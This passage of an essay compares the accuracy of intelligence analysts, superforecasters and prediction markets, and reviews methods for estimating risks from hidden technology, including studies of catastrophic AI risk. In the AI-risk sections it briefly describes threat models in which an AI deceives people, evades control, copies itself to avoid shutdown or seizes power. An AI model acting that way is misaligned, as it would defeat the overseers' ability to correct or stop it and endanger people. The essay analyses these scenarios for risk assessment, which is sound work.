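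The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a public forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it. The project asked thousands of volunteers to state probabilities directly. Each year it put the most accurate 2 percent, called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues compared the two systems in a 2015 paper. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment, report that the comparison covered 139 questions that ran on both platforms between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The classified market had an average daily Brier score of 0.23. The project's best method of combining volunteers' forecasts scored 0.15, which is about 35 percent less error on either Brier scale.

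That method took the latest forecasts from a selection of volunteers and gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious because each person may hold only part of the evidence.

Goldstein's group picked this method after comparing the results of about twenty, and choosing this way can make the winner look better than it is. But several of the other methods were within 2 percent of it, so luck in the selection explains little of the gap.

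### How the 30 percent claim spread

The claim that outsiders beat analysts by 30 percent is older than Goldstein's paper. On 1 November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who could read secret data. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know where the figure came from, but suggest that it may have come from the previous year's questions.

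The Long Now Foundation (2015) repeated the claim in a summary of a talk by Tetlock, saying superforecasters were doing 30 percent better than professional intelligence officers with classified access. Some of the project's own researchers wrote much the same in 2017. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a more careful version, in which the project beat a prediction market of analysts by "25 or 30 percent".

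The popular version of Goldstein's comparison misdescribes both sides. The winning forecasts pooled the predictions of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and they beat a market price, not the judgment of a typical analyst. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that their company's website had added to the confusion, and that nobody has data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

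The year after a method beat the classified market, a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as that method. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would also have beaten the classified market, but the comparison combines results from two years with different questions.

### How much of the gap came from the method

The strongest criticism of the claim is in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy. The review points out that Goldstein's group combined the volunteers' forecasts in several ways, and that the choice of method determined who won.

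| How the project combined outsiders' forecasts | Result against the classified market |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, pushed towards 0 or 1 | Clearly more accurate |
| Prediction market | About equally accurate |
| Simple average | Clearly less accurate |

An experiment within the Good Judgment Project supports this criticism. *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, reports that the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities on 261 events. The market beat the simple average of the stated probabilities and lost only after the researchers weighted and adjusted those probabilities. Neither group had secret information, so the method alone was enough to change which forecasts were more accurate.

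The second row of the table is therefore the fairest test of secret information, because both sides used markets. It suggests that classified access gave the analysts little or no net advantage on these questions over the volunteers, who received gift cards worth $150 for a year's work. Secrets may still have helped the analysts while other factors held them back. A classified market has fewer potential traders, which can make its prices less reliable. Some analysts may also have treated the market as a break from work and forecast on subjects they knew little about.

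Analysts may also have trusted secrets too much. A commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information. If the analysts did this, even an accurate secret report could have made a forecast worse.

The scoring may also have favoured the volunteers. When an event happens early, its question closes and only the first few days count towards the average. Forecasters can therefore improve their average score by starting with a higher probability than the evidence supports. The project rewarded its volunteers on this score, while the classified market used a different rule.

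To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask analysts for probabilities directly and combine them in the same way as the volunteers' forecasts. Markets are also not always less accurate than such polls. Strijbis and colleagues ran a real-money market on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024. It was well calibrated and possibly more accurate than public forecasting polls, though they call that comparison far from conclusive.

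### Markets and analysts' reports

Intelligence analysts mostly write reports, and a market price may not reflect what those reports conclude. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 questions from 41 American intelligence reports and posted them on the classified market. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42.

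The reports were older than the market forecasts, but their age does not seem to explain the accuracy gap, which was smallest for the oldest reports. Vague wording was a bigger problem. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by 50 points or more.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argues that the study partly measured the readers' own skill. Before opening each report, the readers gave their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188 on the 0-to-1 scale. The readers who forecast well also produced more accurate estimates of what the reports meant. Mandel's objection makes it hard to say how accurate the reports were, but a policymaker would have had the same difficulty interpreting them.

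The readers' forecasts also provide a small direct test of whether reading a classified report helps. After reading, their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mandel reports a more impressive average improvement, with the Brier score falling from 0.194 to 0.150. That figure looks doubtful, because the spread reported with it would require nearly every updated forecast to be either exactly right or completely wrong, and Stastny and Lehner mention an updated forecast of 25 percent.

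In 37 cases the readers moved their forecasts away from the report's conclusion, and in 32 of these their forecasts became more accurate. The reports apparently contained useful evidence even when their conclusions were wrong.

### The Canadian record

Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit put numerical probabilities on most of the forecasts in their internal drafts from 2005 to 2011. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) had outside experts check what happened and scored 1,514 of these forecasts.

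The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. They put 94 percent of their forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent.

The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that changing forecasts of 75 percent to 90 percent and 25 percent to 10 percent, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, cut the typical gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect the analysts were wary of overstating a case they would have to defend to their managers.

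In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated words such as "likely" in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found underconfidence.

The same correction, pushing probabilities closer to certainty, could make other forecasts worse. On the American questions that Stastny and Lehner studied, both the market and the reports overestimated how often events would happen. Of 15 events that the market gave a probability of around 70 percent, only four occurred. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was also far too confident, and the correction would have made it worse.

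The Canadian scores are good evidence that government analysts can forecast well, but not that access to secrets was the reason. No outsiders answered the same questions, and some may have been easy. For example, one forecast gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months, and a well-read outsider might have given the same estimate.

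### Why so few agencies keep score

Evidence of this kind is rare partly because the agencies that could produce it seldom do. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the American agencies did not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Funding for the classified prediction market ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market.

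Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear that a crowd would devalue their expertise, and 56 percent to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Almost half said officials did not realise how accurate the crowd forecasts were.

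Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a similar British government effort, a website where civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics forecast anonymously on geopolitical questions. Comparing the scores of those with and without classified access would also test whether secrets help, if enough people in both groups answered the same questions.

### Questions that may never resolve

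All these scores come from questions whose answers became known, usually within a year. Administrators of the classified market settled questions by looking first to BBC News, Reuters or The Economist, or to at least two independent reports. If the news will reveal an answer within months, much of the relevant evidence is probably public already, so access to secrets would add little to a forecast.

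Whether a navy can track submarines is a different kind of question, because the answer itself is secret. An engineer who has worked on the tracking system knows more about it than any number of skilled outsiders. The near-tie between the two markets therefore does not show that classified access would be useless here, though it is a reason not to defer automatically to people with secret reports and no direct knowledge, such as the analysts who relied on Curveball.

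Outsiders would also be unable to use base rates, one of their main tools. The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to start from these rates, which exist for elections and ceasefires but not for unproven technologies.

A more basic problem is that a Brier score can't be calculated without a known outcome. Stastny and Lehner had to drop only two of their 105 original questions as unresolvable, while Mandel and Barnes set aside about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. With secret programs, researchers might have to drop most of the questions. The remaining questions would mainly concern programs that came to light, so a forecaster's score on them could be a poor guide to their accuracy on the dropped ones. Historians can sometimes supply answers decades later, as they have for many nuclear estimates, but too late to help anyone choose between forecasters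 now.

Rewording a question to make it resolvable can reward forecasters who are wrong about the underlying fact. Suppose someone had asked in 1980 whether the Soviet government would admit to a biological weapons program by the end of 1985, which it did not. A forecaster who was 90 percent sure the program existed, and answered 90 percent, would have received a Brier score of 0.81 on the 0-to-1 scale, where 0 is best. One who thought there was no program and answered 5 percent would have scored 0.0025. A more careful forecaster could have believed in the program and still answered 5 percent, but the score would then have measured their judgment of Soviet candour rather than of whether the program existed.

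Another approach is to score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers, which is called reciprocal scoring. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about catastrophes as far ahead as 2100, and used this method for dates after 2030. Hadshar, writing with the institute, cites some evidence that people who do this well also forecast short-range events accurately, but says it is unclear whether that holds over decades. There is also little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects like AI. The superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

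Reciprocal scoring is especially unsuited to questions that depend on secrets. If none of the participants knows about a program, they can predict one another's forecasts perfectly and all be wrong. A participant who did know about it would have to set that knowledge aside to predict the others' forecasts.

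## Published methods for forecasting with hidden information

Forecasters of secret programs rarely have a track record to rely on, so several published methods are meant to improve their estimates by clarifying the wording, laying out the reasoning or allowing for mistakes in it. Researchers have tested some of these methods in experiments, while others are still proposals.

### Fixing what the words mean

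In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped write it and later ran the CIA's estimates office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack happening. A State Department official told Kent he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

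In a 1964 article, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed a fixed range of probabilities for each phrase that expresses likelihood. The 2015 US intelligence standard sets ranges for seven such phrases. An analyst estimates a probability, even a rough one, and gives the reader the phrase whose range includes it.

| US standard | Range | Nearest phrase in Kent's scale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
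| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American phrases on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time without a guide, and 66 percent when the range appeared in brackets beside the phrase. A link to the full table or a pop-up note helped little. A common scale therefore helps mainly when the numbers are beside the phrase, and even then many readers misunderstand it.

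The main objection is that the phrases discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues examined almost 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Rounding the forecasts to categories like these made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss matters even more for catastrophes, because the lowest American phrase covers nothing below 1 percent. An analyst therefore has no standard way to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand danger from a one-in-a-million danger.

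### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed this method to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) sets out eight steps:

1. List the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the important evidence, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but does not.
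3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and mark which items fit which hypotheses.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and drop evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Try to disprove each hypothesis, and favour the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be mistaken or deceptive.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the less likely ones.
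8. Name future events that would show that the situation is changing.

The fourth step addresses the mistake that American analysts made about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which fitted both centrifuges and rockets.

Heuer also warned analysts not to dismiss deception just because they saw no sign of it, since skilful deception leaves few signs. He advised them to keep the possibility open until a systematic search had found nothing. Analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an empty search should count, which they can't do with a table of what fits and what doesn't.

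Experiments have found little benefit from the method. In a small study by Lehner and colleagues (2008), it reduced people's tendency to favour their first idea, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested 50 intelligence analysts on a puzzle in which the correct probabilities could be calculated (*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, 2018). Half had just learned the method and were told to use it. These analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other half's. A separate report on the experiment found that the trained analysts had not followed all the steps.

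The result may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of using the method as to its logic. A puzzle is also easier to score than a real intelligence problem, but it leaves out much of what makes real problems difficult, such as working out which hypotheses to consider. Still, agencies have taught the method for decades, and its supporters have not produced good evidence that it makes analysts more accurate.

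A simple statistical correction did much better in the same experiment. Many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent. Mandel and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to total 100 percent and then averaged the analysts' answers, which reduced the typical error by 61 percent.

### Splitting a pathway into conditional steps

A forecaster can also divide a threat pathway into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the estimates. If the first step is the existence of a technology that outsiders cannot check, the rest of the forecast is conditional on that technology existing, and readers can supply their own probability that it does.

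*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, divides its forecast into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance to the first step, that by 2070 people would be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level, at a reasonable cost. He gave the five later steps, which run from strong incentives to build such systems to a permanent loss of human control, probabilities of 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. The product of all six is about 5 percent. If a reader is certain that the technology will arrive, the first step can be left out, and the product is about 8 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

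Multiplying many guessed probabilities can produce an estimate that is too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail, and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each. Multiplied together, those chances came to about 2 percent, and Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than it seemed at the outset. Forecasters who imagine each stage separately tend to miss this. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

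The product can also be too high, because a detailed story is often more convincing than it should be. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

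Small errors in each step's probability also compound. Six steps at 60 percent each give a final probability of about 5 percent, while six at 80 percent give about 26 percent. Few forecasters could show that 60 percent was right and 80 percent wrong for a step that has never happened. The final probability is therefore less reliable than its decimal places suggest, and the method is most useful for showing where two people disagree.

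Conditional forecasts are also hard to test because researchers can score them only if their conditions come true. If nobody builds the technology, researchers can't check the later estimates.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Specialists sometimes conclude that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, or that it is impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the specialists' argument is sound. The argument could be wrong, so the full probability has two parts:

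P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the specialists' argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability the specialists give, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is flawed.

In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks catastrophe is unlikely and gives it a one in a thousand chance. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate, while the possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

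A tiny risk estimate therefore cannot be more reliable than the argument behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. A physicist who studied its safety spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If that figure replaced the one in a billion in the example, the total would still be one in a million. The same holds when specialists call something impossible, because that makes P(X|A) zero but leaves the second part unchanged.

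Ord and colleagues look for evidence of how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

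- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

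Such errors are more likely in a long argument. One safety analysis for an earlier American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, researchers found a flaw in its safety case. It had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

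The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, so P(X|not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw. The main objection to using the formula is that P(X|not A) is the hardest number to estimate. If the reader in the example had chosen one in ten for it, the total would have been one in 10,000, while choosing one in a million would have made the total about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that for the Geneva collider "we really have very little idea" what the number should be.

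They answer several other objections. One is that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. They reply that an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another is that the formula might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. Their own argument might also be wrong, but they calculate that even with a 90 percent chance of that, the one in a billion risk in their example should still rise to about one in ten million.

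The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva gave three arguments that any tiny black holes it made would be harmless. First, the black holes would evaporate. Second, any that didn't would keep an electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped in the Earth without harming it. Third, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars shows that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed, but Ord and colleagues still wanted more work on the chance of that happening.

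### Writing scenarios and pricing them

All these methods start from a danger that someone has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find dangers that nobody has thought of. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and they aim to move as many as possible from the third group to the second.

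The proposal for AI is modeled on an exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario describes a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta and gives the date, time and wind direction. For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on a new story.

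The total is the sum of each scenario's frequency multiplied by its average loss. With invented numbers, a catastrophe expected once in 200 years that would cost $100 billion adds $500 million a year. An analyst who relied on past events and noticed only 30 percent of such risks would count $150 million and miss the other $350 million.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that this analyst will underestimate the total, but the proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently guessed ten times too high, they would put the example at $5 billion a year, and the analyst who ignored most of the danger would be closer to the truth. The paper's safeguard is to separate the two groups, because underwriters can more easily give a low probability to a frightening story they did not write. That seems sensible, but the procedure still depends on detailed stories,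 and the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied judged a more detailed story more likely.

The Treasury exercise is also a precedent for only half of the procedure, since its questions to insurers are mainly about losses. Insurers know a good deal about what a contaminated city centre would cost, but they have much less evidence for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If it never happens, no later event will correct their estimate.

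Nobody has yet tried the full procedure on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues write that trying it is the best way to find out whether it has value. They list further limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, although a failed power grid could bring down other systems. Writers will tend to imagine dangers that resemble familiar ones. Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system trying to evade control could avoid whatever people had prepared for. Some scenarios would therefore have to stay private, so fewer people could check them.

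A scenario can describe what a secret technology would do without explaining how it works, but the underwriters would still have to guess whether the technology exists.

### How AI-risk studies treat unknown technology

Studies of catastrophic risk from AI have dealt with this problem in three ways. One study left out unknown technology, another included it in a single overall probability, and a third collected separate forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress.

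RAND, an American research organisation, took the first approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and examined three known dangers: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

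RAND researchers found that nuclear war would very probably leave survivors. They could not say whether engineered diseases were a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. They concluded that powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, which they called "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what AI would contribute. In every scenario, the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people and to keep running without them.

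The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion, because three researchers' failure to find an easy route to extinction through known technology is weak evidence about technology that nobody has invented. But the critics did not name a fourth method, as one reader complained. A forecaster who knows only that an unknown weapon is possible has no way to choose between probabilities of 1 percent and 50 percent.

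The group's other objection, which does not depend on new technology, is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The RAND study is therefore a poor guide to the risk of losing control, which it did not set out to measure.

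In the second approach, forecasters give one probability that covers every route to an outcome, known or unknown. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in the spring of 2023. Half were worried about AI, and half, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

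The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160, although the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow, including whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI. The sceptics said that new lethal technologies would be among the developments most likely to change their minds, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe.

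Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would most reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

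The worried participants trusted arguments with many theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that this difference came from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone predicting a break with history has to explain why. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for needing one. Both points seem right, and together they help explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little.

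The institute chose people because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder helped to find the worried ones, so the two medians don't represent expert opinion as a whole. A single overall figure also doesn't show how much of it comes from technology that nobody has yet shown to work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that separated out part of that uncertainty. Experts gave different probabilities of a catastrophe for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The survey defined a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

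| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is the "if this technology exists, then" format, with AI itself as the technology. It lets people who disagree about the speed of progress use the same forecasts, but anyone who wants one overall figure has to supply the probability of each scenario. Faster progress may not explain all of the fivefold difference by 2050 and 2100, because experts may have imagined that a world with rapid progress would also have weaker regulation.

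The panel's figures cannot settle the dispute from 2023, because they cover a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far more likely than extinction or permanent collapse. They also don't break the risk down by enabling technology. An expert who gives 10 percent might be thinking of a new weapon, an attack on infrastructure or something with no name yet.

### Choosing actions that suit many possibilities

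Planners can also look for an action that works acceptably well whether or not the technology exists. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a formal version of this approach, called robust decision making. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures, often with a computer model, identify the ones where it fails, and revise it. They end up with a plan and a description of the conditions in which it would fail. American water agencies have used the method to prepare for an uncertain future climate.

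Suppose, with invented numbers, that a navy relies on submarines that nobody can track today. It could spend $30 billion now on a second kind of nuclear force. If someone learned to track the submarines, emergency replacements would cost $500 billion without the second force and $100 billion with it.

| Total cost | Nobody can track submarines | Someone can |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on submarines alone | 0 | $500 billion |
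| Add a second force now | $30 billion | $130 billion |

A planner who wants to avoid the worst regret will add the second force, because it can waste at most $30 billion, while going without it could cost an extra $370 billion. This planner doesn't need to estimate the chance of tracking. A planner who wants the lowest average cost should buy the second force only if that chance is above 7.5 percent. The hidden fact still matters to this planner, who only has to judge whether its probability is above or below 7.5 percent, as with the decision to replace old encryption.

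AI researchers recommend measures of this kind. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues list the technical questions whose answers would help governments most, and they link some of those answers to the value of resilience, redundancy and several ways to project military power. In a RAND crisis exercise about a robot insurgency, participants prioritised stronger infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a response plan written in advance (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Vermeer favours fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would reduce the danger of extinction whether or not AI caused it. He also supports AI safety research because it would help with smaller and more certain harms.

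These measures cost money that could go to known problems, and some are only general precautions. Better disease surveillance helps with many outbreaks, but it doesn't help a navy whose submarines have become detectable. Spreading preparation thinly across many threats may leave a society badly prepared for the technology that turns out to exist.

Stopping AI development is the most cautious option and would require the largest sacrifice. Vermeer rejects it because people would lose large benefits to avoid a catastrophe that is "highly uncertain". The Existential Risk Observatory considers waiting irresponsible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to justify acting. Critics call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", because it would let anyone demand any sacrifice by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar*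 replies that people's estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny.

Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project agreed that even their much lower figures were worryingly high, and one called a 1 percent risk high. They could therefore support inexpensive precautions without accepting the worried group's 20 percent. Halting AI would cost so much more that whether it is justified could depend on whether the risk is 0.12 percent or 20 percent, and none of these methods has closed that gap.
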